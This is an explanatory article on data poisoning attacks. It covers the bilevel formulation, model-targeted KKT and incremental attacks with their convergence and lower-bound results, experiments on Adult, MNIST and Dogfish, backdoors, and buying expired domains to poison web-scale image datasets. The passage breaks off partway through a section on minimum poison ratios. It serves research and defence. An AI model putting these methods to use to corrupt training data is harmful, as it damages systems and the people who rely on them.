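# Data poisoning attacks that steer a learned model toward a target

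## How training data determines a model, and what a poisoner can change

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It differs from an evasion attack, which disguises an input to an already trained model and leaves the model unchanged. Attackers can poison training data because many systems learn from material that outsiders supply. Spam filters retrain on incoming mail, malware detectors on files that anyone may submit, and large language and image models on pages from the open web.

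An attacker who controls only data can change a model's parameters only through training, which also fits the model to the clean data. How far the attacker can push the model therefore depends on how training turns examples into parameters.

### Training as minimising average loss

A spam filter represents each email as a list of numbers $x$, called features, which might record the words in the email. Each email's label $y$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. If the filter is a linear classifier, it has one weight for each feature, and these weights are its parameters $\theta$. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and predicts spam if the total $\theta^\top x$ is above zero.

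Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, work with the logistic loss:

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,\theta^\top x}\right)$$

The product $y\,\theta^\top x$ is the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The loss shrinks as the margin grows. Training searches for the parameters that minimise the average loss over all examples, usually plus a regularisation term that penalises large parameters to keep the model from fitting a few odd examples too closely. The clean model is the one trained this way on unpoisoned data.

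The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction that increases the loss, so training moves the parameters the opposite way until the average gradient is zero. Logistic loss is convex, meaning that its graph has no separate valleys, so any point with zero gradient is a true minimum. Adding a penalty such as the sum of the squared weights makes that minimum unique, so the data determine the model completely. Neural networks lack this property. The same examples can lead a network to different parameters depending on where training starts and in what order the examples arrive, so *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) keeps the order the same before and after poisoning.

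### One added example

At the clean model the individual gradients do not vanish; they cancel. Some emails pull the weights one way and others pull them back. Now add one more email. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\; y\,x, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Because training moves against the gradient, the new email shifts the weights along its feature vector $x$, in the direction that makes the model more likely to predict the email's label. The factor in front of $x$ scales this shift. It is about 0.05 for an email that the clean model classifies correctly with a margin of 3, and about 0.95, twenty times as much, for one that it gets wrong by the same amount. The examples that the model gets most wrong therefore shift the weights most, which is why a few outliers can dominate the result.

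Once the weights start to move, the clean emails no longer cancel. Their average loss rises and their combined gradient points back towards the old position. The weights come to rest where the two pulls balance. For a small shift, Koh and Liang approximate the distance by

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L$$

where $n$ is the number of clean examples and $H$, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average clean loss curves upwards in each direction. More clean data means a smaller shift. The direction matters as well: where clean examples vary a great deal the bowl is steep and they resist strongly, and where they hardly vary they resist little. A word that occurs in no clean email is the extreme case, since changing its weight costs the clean data nothing and only regularisation holds it in place.

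Koh and Liang checked the approximation by deleting single examples and retraining. For a logistic classifier on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely, and for a small neural network that had not finished converging, the correlation was still 0.86. However, the formula is a local approximation for small changes, and a poisoner with many examples wants to make larger ones.

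The effect of a small change to the training data depends on the target. In a second experiment, Koh and Liang trained only the last layer of an image network, in effect a linear classifier, on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. For each test picture the model had classified correctly, they tried to flip the prediction by altering a single training picture too slightly for the eye to notice. This worked for 335 of the 591 test pictures, or 57%. Altering ten training pictures per attack worked for all but one. They expected the attack to become harder with more training data, as the $1/n$ in the formula suggests.

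### What the attacker controls and knows

Threat models, the assumptions under which researchers study an attack, differ first in which parts of the training data the attacker can change. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, assume an attacker who can add examples with any features and labels but cannot edit or delete existing ones, since that typically requires administrative access to the system. A clean-label attacker changes features while someone else assigns the labels, and a label-flipping attacker changes only the labels. In regression, where the label is a continuous quantity such as a temperature, the attacker can shift it by a small or large amount. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) treats an attacker who can change both features and labels as the most general case.

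Whether an attacker can choose the labels on poisoned data depends on how data reach the learner. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit a file to a shared database but antivirus software decides whether to label it malicious. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes an attacker who also can't choose labels. The attacker writes the bodies of emails, and the filter always learns from those emails as spam. If they consist of ordinary words, the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

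Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they control. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the type of model and the training settings, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the finished system returns to queries. There are many possibilities in between. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes attackers along four dimensions: which features they know, which learning algorithm, which training examples, and which features they can modify. An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge can train a substitute model on similar data, design the poison against it, and hope that the poison also works on the victim's model. Even an attacker with little knowledge and control can be worth studying. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers one who can only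 flip labels, and who knows that the victim uses a linear classifier but not its loss, training procedure or weights.

An attack can succeed even when the attacker has only partial knowledge of the target. Nelson and colleagues tried to make a spam filter block particular legitimate emails by guessing words that each would contain. When they guessed only 30% of the words correctly, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the target emails.

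### Measuring the budget

Papers report the amount of poison in two ways, and the difference is easy to overlook. The poison ratio $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The poison share $\lambda$ is the poisoned fraction of the whole training set. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, use both and convert between them:

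$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

| Poisoned examples added to 10,000 clean ones | Poison ratio ε | Poison share λ |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1.01% | 1.00% |
| 300 | 3.00% | 2.91% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% |

The first row comes from the spam experiment, which added 101 attack emails to 10,000 ordinary ones so that the attack emails made up 1% of the total. The two measures are nearly the same at such low levels but differ more at high ones. A ratio above 100% means there is more poison than clean data, and some published attacks on neural networks have needed a ratio that high to have a noticeable effect.

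If an attacker replaces examples instead of adding them, the training set stays the same size, so the poisoned share of the set equals the fraction replaced.

The share of poisoned examples can also understate the size of an attack. In one version of the spam attack, the attack emails made up only 2% of the training emails but contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, because each included a large part of a dictionary. Poisoning more examples doesn't always take more effort, either. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* points out that sensors of the same make share weaknesses, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many more with almost no extra effort.

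### Five kinds of goal

The oldest aim is to lower a model's overall accuracy until it is useless. NIST notes that ordinary performance checks usually reveal such an attack because the damage is large and general. An attacker who targets one input tries to avoid detection by making the model err on a chosen email or picture and behave normally elsewhere. Suciu and colleagues measure the side effects by dividing the poisoned model's performance by the clean model's. A value near 1 means that few people would notice the attack.

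Subgroup attacks lie between the two. They target every input of a certain kind, for instance all records that share a few features. According to NIST, the amount of poison they need grows in proportion to the size of the group. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The attacker therefore has to poison the training data and later put the trigger into an input.

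A model-targeted attack starts from a target model, the exact parameters the attacker wants training to produce, instead of a kind of error. The attacker then looks for data that bring training close to that target. Training on the clean and poisoned data together produces the induced model, and the gap between the induced model and the target measures how far the attack fell short. Suya and colleagues argue for separating the choice of target from the search for data because a target model can represent any of the other goals. To cause errors on a subgroup, for example, the attacker chooses parameters that fail on it, and the rest of the method stays the same. Their paper concentrates on reaching the target and uses an existing heuristic to choose it, though an attack that reaches a badly chosen target exactly is still a poor attack.

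### The two-level problem

An attacker who wants the most damaging data faces an optimisation problem with another one inside it. In the notation of the survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, slightly simplified, the attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(V, \theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta\; L(D \cup D_p, \theta)$$

$D$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the poison, and $V$ is a separate set of examples on which the attacker measures the damage. The inner problem on the right is ordinary training. The outer problem is the attacker's choice of data, and its value depends on $\theta^*$, which is known only after training and changes whenever a poisoned example changes. Attacks with other goals have a different outer problem, but it still contains the training problem. For example, an attack on one input minimises the loss for the wrong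 answer on that input while keeping the model accurate on other inputs.

Retraining the model to test every candidate poisoned point would be far too slow. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, avoided this for the support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. The boundary shifts smoothly when one training point moves slightly, so the attacker can calculate which direction increases the damage and move the poisoned point that way step by step. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single poisoned image raised the error from between 2 and 5% to between 15 and 20% in the runs shown. Mislabelling a random image raised it much less. The small training set makes the attack look more powerful, since one image is already about 1% of the data, and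 the results varied considerably from run to run.

The method also showed the weakness of step-by-step search, which can stop at a point that is only locally optimal. This can happen because the outer problem of choosing the poison is not convex, even though training a support vector machine is. With neural networks, computation is a further obstacle, because the attacker has to trace the effect of each example through a long training run. Fixing a target model in advance removes part of the difficulty because its parameters are then known. The attacker can compute every example's gradient at those parameters directly and check whether any poison would make training stop there.

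### From spam filters to the open web

Poisoning was studied in theory before it was carried out in practice. Lu and colleagues trace their setting to the malicious-noise model that Kearns and Li studied in 1988, in which an adversary inserts bad examples into a learner's data. According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack was in 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. The spam-filter work followed in 2008. The 2012 attack on support vector machines made the choice of poison an explicit optimisation problem, and others extended it to linear and logistic regression. BadNets, the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, appeared in 2017, as did Koh and Liang's nearly invisible changes to training pictures.

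Most of this work assumed that the attacker had access to the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get that access. Large image datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who downloads the images later gets whatever is at those addresses by then. Some of the domains had expired and were for sale. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. Earlier experiments had found attacks that worked at about that share, but in those the attacker could also change the captions, while someone who buys a domain controls only the images. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they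 examined have since adopted the integrity checks they recommended. Smaller incidents had already happened. Cinà and colleagues count Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, as poisoning in practice.

### Full knowledge as a worst case

Many of the attacks with the clearest mathematics assume the attacker knows the clean data, the model type and the training procedure. Biggio and colleagues call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, and Suya and colleagues say the same of many scenarios. They still make this assumption because it isolates what data alone can do to a model. If a proof shows that no poison within a given budget can produce a certain model, an attacker who knows less cannot produce it either.

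An attack that works with full knowledge may fail against a model whose data and features the attacker has to guess, and Suciu and colleagues warn that overestimating the attacker gives an inaccurate picture of the threat. A failed attack does not show that a model is safe, even if the attacker had full knowledge, because a better search might have found more damaging data. An attacker who knows little can still do serious damage. The crudest attack on a spam filter needed only a dictionary of the victim's language, and it made the filter useless with 1% of the training data poisoned.

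The attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) publishes on the web like anyone else, sees neither the training data nor the model, and does not know which pages a developer will collect. In a full-knowledge analysis, the poison ratio is given, but for this attacker it depends partly on luck.

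## Adding examples until training approaches a chosen model

Step-by-step searches for the most damaging data can stop at a poor local optimum, and attackers have to adapt them to each new goal. Choosing a target model first lets an attacker use the same search for every goal. It also lets researchers ask how few poisoned examples an attacker needs to reach a particular target.

Choosing a target model first, then searching for data that leads training toward it, can greatly reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. Suya and colleagues started from a crude attack that adds mislabelled copies of training examples. On pictures of handwritten 1s and 7s, this attack needed 6,510 added examples to raise the error of a support vector machine (SVM) to about 5%. They then used the resulting model as a target, searched for better data, and came close to the same error with 1,737 examples. For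 errors of about 10% and 15%, they needed 37% and 43% fewer examples than the original attack.

Target parameters are useful even to someone who doesn't build poison. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) finds parameters that misclassify a single test example and uses them to estimate how hard an attack on that example would be. These estimates are meant to help defenders see which inputs are most exposed.

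### Teaching a learner the wrong lesson

The idea came out of research on teaching. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) describes the problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. The learner might be a human student, and the training set the most effective lesson a teacher can design. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) treats the attacker as the teacher.

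Their attacker edits existing data and wants to get close to the target without changing much. For a classifier whose features the attacker can alter, the problem is

$$\min_{X}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat\theta(X)-\bar\theta\|^2 \;+\; \tfrac{w}{2}\,\|X-X_0\|^2$$

$X_0$ holds the original features and $X$ the altered ones. $\hat\theta(X)$ is the model trained on the altered data, and $\bar\theta$ is the target model. The first term measures how far the trained model is from the target, the second measures how much the attack changes the data, and $w$ sets the balance between them.

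The attack is difficult to compute because $\hat\theta(X)$ comes from a training run and has no formula. Mei and Zhu replace the training run with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which its result must satisfy. For a convex loss without constraints, these conditions require only that the gradient of the loss be zero. Because this equation relates the parameters to the data, the attacker can calculate how fast the parameters change as a feature changes. The attacker then shifts the features accordingly, retrains and repeats.

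For an SVM, this calculation shows which examples are worth altering. An SVM usually uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any example with a margin of at least 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1. An example with zero loss does not influence the weights, so changing it slightly has no effect.

Mei and Zhu tried the method on three invented attacks. In one, the attacker wanted a classifier to judge wine quality by alcohol content alone. Mei and Zhu created the target by relabelling 1,600 wines by alcohol content and training an SVM on them. The attack then reached those weights while keeping the true labels, mainly by changing the recorded alcohol values. By their measure, it changed the data by a total of 370, compared with 515 for a simple method that moved each wine just far enough for the target model to fit it. In another, the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore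 the word "credit". Deleting the word from all 4,601 emails would have achieved this with a change of 390, but the attack did it with 232.

The third attack was on a straight line fitted to 101 years of records of how long Lake Mendota in Wisconsin stayed frozen. The line slopes down by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wanted to hide this warming trend. When Mei and Zhu penalised squared changes, the best attack shifted all the points slightly. When they penalised absolute changes, it altered only the last point, by a large amount. Both attacks produced a flat line, so two poisoned datasets that produce the same target model can look quite different to someone inspecting them.

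The method needs a convex learner and data that vary continuously, so it can't be used to choose which labels to flip. Mei and Zhu proved that the attacker's problem is convex in their SVM setting, but in general the search proceeds by small steps and, as Suya and colleagues point out, can end at a poor local optimum.

### Cancelling the gradient at the target

In 2018 Koh, Steinhardt and Liang used the optimality conditions more directly. Suppose the attacker adds a set $D_p$ of $m$ examples to a clean set $D$ of $n$. With a convex loss, training stops at the target if

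$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\nabla \ell(\bar\theta;x,y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\nabla \ell(\bar\theta;x,y)\;+\;(n+m)\,C\,\nabla R(\bar\theta)\;=\;0$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $R$ is the regularisation penalty and $C$ is its strength. Once the attacker has fixed the target and $m$, the first and third terms are plain numbers. The poisoned examples have to supply gradients that cancel them.

The KKT attack relies on a property of two-class problems whose loss depends only on the margin. If a set of poisoned examples produces a given model, then copies of just two examples, one from each class, can produce the same model without making the set larger. The attacker therefore needs to find only two points. For an SVM, this makes the two-level optimization problem convex, so the attacker can't get stuck in a poor local optimum.

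However, the attacker must choose $m$ beforehand and start again for every new value. If $m$ is too small, no pair of points cancels the gradient exactly, and the attack gives only an approximate solution, with no guarantee of how close the induced model will be to the target. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), which instead uses global optimisation to look for the most damaging data, describes the KKT attack's targets as decoy parameters whose optimality the attack enforces only approximately.

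Koh, Steinhardt and Liang choose the target with a rule of thumb. They select training examples by their loss under the clean model, flip their labels, add several copies of the flipped examples to the clean data, and train a model on the result. They vary the selection and the number of copies to get different candidate targets. Among the candidates that meet the attacker's goal, they prefer one with a low loss on the clean data, because clean examples that the target fits badly pull training away from it, and the poison has to outweigh them. This works for linear models, where training a candidate takes little compute. Later attacks on neural networks often make their targets by corrupting a trained network's parameters directly.

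### Closing the gap one example at a time

Suya and colleagues chose targets the same way but changed how the attacker finds poisoning data. In each round of their attack, the attacker trains a model on the clean data and all the poison so far. The attacker then searches every permissible input, with either label, for the example on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most, and adds that example to the poison.

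The chosen example is one that the target handles well and the current model handles badly, so fitting it should bring the current model closer to the target. For a convex loss this is more than a hunch. If $\theta_t$ is the current model, convexity implies

$$-\nabla \ell(\theta_t;x,y)\cdot(\bar\theta-\theta_t)\;\;\ge\;\;\ell(\theta_t;x,y)-\ell(\bar\theta;x,y)$$

The left side measures how strongly the example pulls the parameters towards the target. The right side is the gap in loss that the attacker maximises. A large gap therefore guarantees a pull towards the target, though the example may also pull the parameters sideways, which later examples must correct.

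The largest gap also serves as a measure of progress. Suya and colleagues define the loss-based distance from one model to another as

$$d(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{x,y}\;\big[\ell(\theta_1;x,y)-\ell(\theta_2;x,y)\big]$$

If the distance from the current model to the target is 0.1, the current model's loss exceeds the target's by at most 0.1 on every permissible example. Swapping the two models can change this value, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. For the hinge loss, though, a small distance $d$ means that the two models have similar weights. If the absolute values of each model's weights sum to at most $r$, the absolute differences between their weights sum to at most $r\,d$.

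The attacker can stop at a fixed budget, at a chosen distance from the target, or once the model is inaccurate enough, and doesn't need to know the budget in advance. The attack finds the examples in sequence, but the victim shuffles them with the clean data and trains once on everything, so the attacker doesn't need to control their order. The attack retrains a model in every round, which is quick for linear models. Adding two copies of each example roughly halved the running time on the digit images and lowered the success rate by at most 0.7%.

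### How quickly the gap closes

The main theorem in the preprint by Suya and colleagues concerns the loss-based distance after $T$ poisoned examples. The attack produces a model whose distance from the target is at most

$$\frac{\alpha(T)\;+\;L(D,\bar\theta)-L(D,\theta_c)}{\gamma\,T}$$

Here $L(D,\cdot)$ is the total loss on the clean data and $\theta_c$ is the clean model. The difference between the two losses measures how much worse the target fits the clean data than the clean model does. This excess loss doesn't grow as the attacker adds poison, so its contribution after dividing by $T$ shrinks as $T$ increases. For the same $T$, a target with half the excess loss has half the contribution.

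The term $\alpha(T)$ comes from online learning, in which a learner repeatedly picks parameters and then sees a new loss. Its regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. Suya and colleagues treat the clean data as the first round and each poisoned example as another round. When the victim retrains, it then acts as a learner that always picks the best parameters for all the rounds so far. The target is one of the fixed choices against which regret is measured, so the gaps in loss, added up over all rounds, can't exceed the regret plus the target's excess loss on the clean data. If this sum is limited, the average gap shrinks as rounds are added. At least one round must have a gap no larger than the average, so the guarantee applies to the best model produced during the attack, which may not be the last.

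The constant $\gamma$ accounts for regularisation. Each new example adds a little more of the penalty on large parameters, which can work against a target with large weights. For an SVM with the usual penalty, and in the simplest case of unrestricted features, $\gamma$ is at least $1-2C\,R(\bar\theta)$, so the guarantee weakens as the target's penalty grows. The proof also includes a constant term for the difference between the target's penalty and the clean model's. The theorem's statement omits this term, but it doesn't affect the limit.

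The abstract of the paper's preprint gives the distance to the target as inversely proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of poisoned examples. The abstract Suya and colleagues published at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning omits this rate. The body of each version includes a proof that the regret grows no faster than $\log T$, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as $\log T / T$, which is the rate to rely on. For 10,000 poisoned examples, ignoring constants, $1/\sqrt{T}$ is 0.01 and $\log T / T$ is about 0.0009. A regret that grew like $\sqrt{T}$ would give the square-root rate, so the rate in the preprint's abstract may be left over from an earlier draft with a weaker bound.

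The conference version also tightens the condition on the target. Suya and colleagues call a model attainable if some dataset would make training produce it as the unique minimum. The theorem now requires the target to be attainable even when regularisation is $1+\delta$ times as strong as the victim's, for some positive $\delta$. By the preprint's argument, this margin keeps $\gamma$ at or above $\delta/(1+\delta)$, and without it $\gamma$ could in principle fall to zero. Suya and colleagues also warn that the attack may not converge for a convex loss without a strongly convex penalty, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The weights can then jump around from one round to the next.

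### The fewest examples that could work

A second theorem sets a minimum on the poison for any addition-only attack, whatever method the attacker uses. To see why there must be a minimum, compare the target with some rival model $\theta$. On the clean data, with regularisation included, the rival may have the lower total loss. Training will prefer the rival unless the poison makes up the difference, and each poisoned example can favour the target by only so much. The number of poisoned examples must therefore be at least

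$$\frac{L(D,\bar\theta)-L(D,\theta)+nC\,\big(R(\bar\theta)-R(\theta)\big)}{\max_{x,y}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\bar\theta;x,y)\big]+C\,\big(R(\theta)-R(\bar\theta)\big)}$$

The numerator is the rival's lead on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one example can reduce that lead. If the lead is 500 and one example can reduce it by at most 2, the attacker needs at least 250 examples. Every rival gives a valid lower bound, so the largest one is the best. Suya and colleagues try every model that arises during their attack as a rival. On the digit and animal pictures, the largest value appeared midway through the attack, so running it for longer would not have improved the bound.

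This minimum applies to reproducing one model exactly. Getting close to that model may take fewer examples, and the paper gives a looser bound for that case. Lu and colleagues later derived an easily computed threshold for the poison ratio, below which a given target cannot be reached.

### Incomes, digits and animals

Suya and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets. Adult contains records of people labelled by whether they earn more than $50,000, and the experiments used 15,682 of these records for training. The attacker wanted the classifier to label every low-income person in a chosen group as high-income. To choose the groups, the researchers divided the records into 20 clusters of similar people and picked three in which the clean model classified every low-income person correctly. MNIST 1–7 contains 13,007 pictures of handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish is the set of 1,800 pictures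 of dogs and fish from Koh and Liang's experiment. The attacker wanted to raise the overall error on those two datasets.

The next table shows the SVM results. Accuracy is for the attacked subgroup on Adult and for the whole test set on the other datasets. Both attacks had the same target model and added the same number of examples.

| Target | Examples added | Poison ratio ε | Lower bound | Accuracy after KKT attack | Accuracy after incremental attack |
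|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first subgroup | 1,866 | 11.9% | 1,667 | 15.4% | 0.5% |
| Adult, second subgroup | 2,097 | 13.4% | 1,831 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Adult, third subgroup | 2,163 | 13.8% | 1,863 | 20.3% | 0.3% |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 1,737 | 13.4% | 874 | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 5,458 | 42.0% | 3,850 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 6,192 | 47.6% | 4,904 | 82.7% | 85.9% |
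| Dogfish, 10% error | 32 | 1.8% | 15 | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 89 | 4.9% | 45 | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 169 | 9.4% | 83 | 71.8% | 71.7% |

On Adult, the lower bound is between 86% and 89% of the number of poisoning examples the attack used, so no attack could have produced the same models with much less poison. The gap is wider on MNIST 1–7, where the attack used 1,737 examples for 5% error against a bound of 874, and on Dogfish, where it used about twice the bound throughout. Either a more efficient attack exists or the true minimum is higher than the bound. Suya and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because the bound stopped rising midway through the attack.

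The poison ratios aren't directly comparable across datasets because the researchers stopped at different loss-based distances from the target model: 2.0 on Dogfish, 0.1 on MNIST 1–7 and 0.01 on Adult. The looser threshold is part of the reason Dogfish appears to need so little poison. Within MNIST 1–7, where the ratios are comparable, doubling the intended error from 5% to 10% took three times as much poison. The resulting ratio of 42% is far higher than an outsider could expect to achieve in most systems.

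A model can move steadily toward the target while its test accuracy falls slowly at first and then quickly. For the 15% target on MNIST 1–7, accuracy fell only from the clean model's 98.9% to 97.3% after 60% of the poison was added, so someone watching only test accuracy would have noticed little by then. It then fell to 92.7% with 80% of the poison and to 85.9% with all of it.

For the SVM, the two attacks do equally well at raising overall error, though the KKT attack is slightly better in two rows of the MNIST 1–7 results. The incremental attack is clearly better on the Adult subgroups, where the KKT attack was erratic. On the first subgroup, the KKT attack lowered accuracy to 1.1% with 80% of the poison, but accuracy rose back to 15.4% with the full amount. With the full amount, the incremental attack's model was more than 50 times closer to the target than the KKT attack's, in both loss-based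 distance and ordinary distance between the parameters. Suya and colleagues think this is because the KKT attack aims to match the target exactly with too few examples, while the incremental attack adds whichever example helps most at each step.

With logistic regression the difference is much larger.

| Target | Examples added | Poison ratio ε | Accuracy after KKT attack | Accuracy after incremental attack |
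|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first subgroup | 2,005 | 12.8% | 24.3% | 0.4% |
| Adult, second subgroup | 1,630 | 10.4% | 95.8% | 0.5% |
| Adult, third subgroup | 2,428 | 15.5% | 60.2% | 0.6% |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 756 | 5.8% | 96.9% | 95.2% |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 2,113 | 16.2% | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 3,907 | 30.0% | 97.1% | 87.1% |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 62 | 3.4% | 98.8% | 89.0% |
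| Dogfish, 20% error | 120 | 6.7% | 99.5% | 80.7% |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 181 | 10.1% | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The KKT attack largely failed. On Dogfish it left the classifier slightly more accurate than the clean model, which scored 98.5%. With the logistic loss, the search for the attack's two points is no longer convex and is very hard to solve. The incremental attack has a similar problem, since the gap between two logistic losses can have several peaks and a search may miss the highest. It is less affected because a good example is nearly as useful as the best one. If the search always finds a gap that is at least some fixed fraction of the largest, a similar convergence guarantee holds. But underestimating the largest gap makes the denominator of the lower bound too small and the bound too high, so the table has no bounds for logistic regression.

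### Cheaper targets

By the theorem, the number of examples an attacker must add depends on the target model's loss on the clean data, so two targets with the same error rate can require very different numbers. Suya and colleagues tested this by improving the heuristic for choosing targets. The original heuristic picks examples to mislabel by their loss under the clean model, while the improved one updates that model as it picks. For the SVM on MNIST 1–7, both versions produced targets with similar test accuracy, and the attack ran until the trained model was within 0.1 of each target.

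| Intended error | Clean loss, original target | Clean loss, improved target | Examples needed, original | Examples needed, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,255 | 1,767 | 2,170 | 1,340 |
| 10% | 4,941 | 3,233 | 5,810 | 2,432 |
| 15% | 5,428 | 4,642 | 6,762 | 3,206 |

The improved targets needed between 38% and 58% less poison. The counts for the original targets are somewhat higher here than in the main experiment, so it is safest to compare counts only within this table. Clean loss explains only part of the difference. The improved 15% target and the original 10% target have similar clean losses, 4,642 and 4,941, yet one took 3,206 examples and the other 5,810. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the distance, and the number of examples needed also depends on how much each available example can favour the target.

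An attacker who wants a 10% error may also need less poison by targeting a model with a 15% error and stopping once the trained model's error reaches 10%. With a low-loss target of 15% error, the incremental attack lowered the SVM's accuracy to 88.6% at a poison ratio of 15% and to 84.3% at 30%. At the same ratios, the min-max attack, a strong method designed specifically to lower overall accuracy, reduced it only to 93.9% and 92.9%.

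With better targets, an attack on Adult can also succeed with fewer examples than the lower bounds in the main experiment. In a further experiment on three subgroups with perfect clean accuracy, Suya and colleagues picked targets that were more wrong about the subgroup than necessary but still fitted the other data fairly well. They stopped as soon as the SVM misclassified the whole subgroup, which took between 1,179 and 1,268 examples. The bounds in the main experiment were all above 1,660, but each applies to one particular model, and many models misclassify the same people. "Nearly optimal" on Adult therefore means nearly optimal for the model that the attack produced, and an attacker who cares only about the errors can use considerably fewer examples.

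Some groups are also harder to attack than others. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* applies the same attack to subgroups of artificial datasets, varying how well separated the classes are and how many labels are wrong. As expected from the theorem, groups tend to be harder to attack when any model that misclassifies them fits the clean data much worse than the clean model does.

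### How far the results carry over

The guarantees hold only for a convex loss, but Suya and colleagues also tried the attack on a small neural network trained on MNIST 1–7, aiming to make it classify 1s as 7s. The unmodified attack failed, and even simple label flipping gave wildly different results depending on the network's random starting weights. They then fixed the starting weights and trained on all the data at once. The largest gap in loss fell sharply within a few rounds, but accuracy on the 1s hardly changed, even with half as much poison as clean data. Further changes made the attack work on this network under controlled conditions, but it remained unstable on convolutional networks, the standard type for images.

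The method requires full knowledge, because at every step the attacker retrains the victim's exact model on the victim's exact data. If the attacker uses a substitute dataset instead, as Biggio and colleagues suggest, the clean gradients that the poison has to cancel are only estimates, and the bounds on distance no longer strictly apply. The label-flipping attacker in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* couldn't use the method, because it requires computing a gap in loss and that attacker doesn't know the loss. But that attacker has an easier task, because any parameters that give the chosen label to one test point will do.

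The attacker may also add any valid input with any label. A poisoned picture must have pixel values in the normal range but need not look like a digit. If one example could create an unlimited gap in loss, the lower bound would be zero, and Suya and colleagues note that a few poisoned examples, perhaps only one, might then be enough. Tighter limits on the inputs leave the attacker less to optimise. On Adult, where 53 of the 57 features are yes-or-no values, simply flipping labels did almost as well on one subgroup, reducing its accuracy to 2.8%. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied data that follow bell curves in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They proved that linear classifiers can resist attacks on their overall accuracy without any defence if the classes are far apart and vary little, and the set of permissible poison is small.

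The victim in these experiments trains on every example, including the poisoned ones. Suya and colleagues left defences for later work but expect that a defence could make the attack harder by limiting which examples the attacker can use. The attack may be especially vulnerable to filtering, because it picks examples that the current model fits much worse than the target does, and a filter that removes badly fitted examples would catch many of them. An attacker could restrict the search to examples that pass the filter, but these would usually move the model less, so the attack would need more of them.

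## How much poison a target model requires

Suya and colleagues could not reliably compute their lower bound for logistic regression. Lu and colleagues found a minimum poison ratio that is much easier to compute. Calculating it requires only the average gradient on the clean data at the target parameters, without any training.

### Clean and poisoned data as a mixture

Lu and colleagues treat the training set as a mixture of two distributions:

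$$\chi = (1-\lambda)\,\mu + \lambda\,\nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the clean data, $\nu$ is the poison, $\lambda$ is the poison share, and $\chi$ is the data the victim trains on. A distribution specifies which examples occur and in what proportions, but not how many there are. Adding 300 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones is therefore the same problem as adding 3,000 to 100,000.

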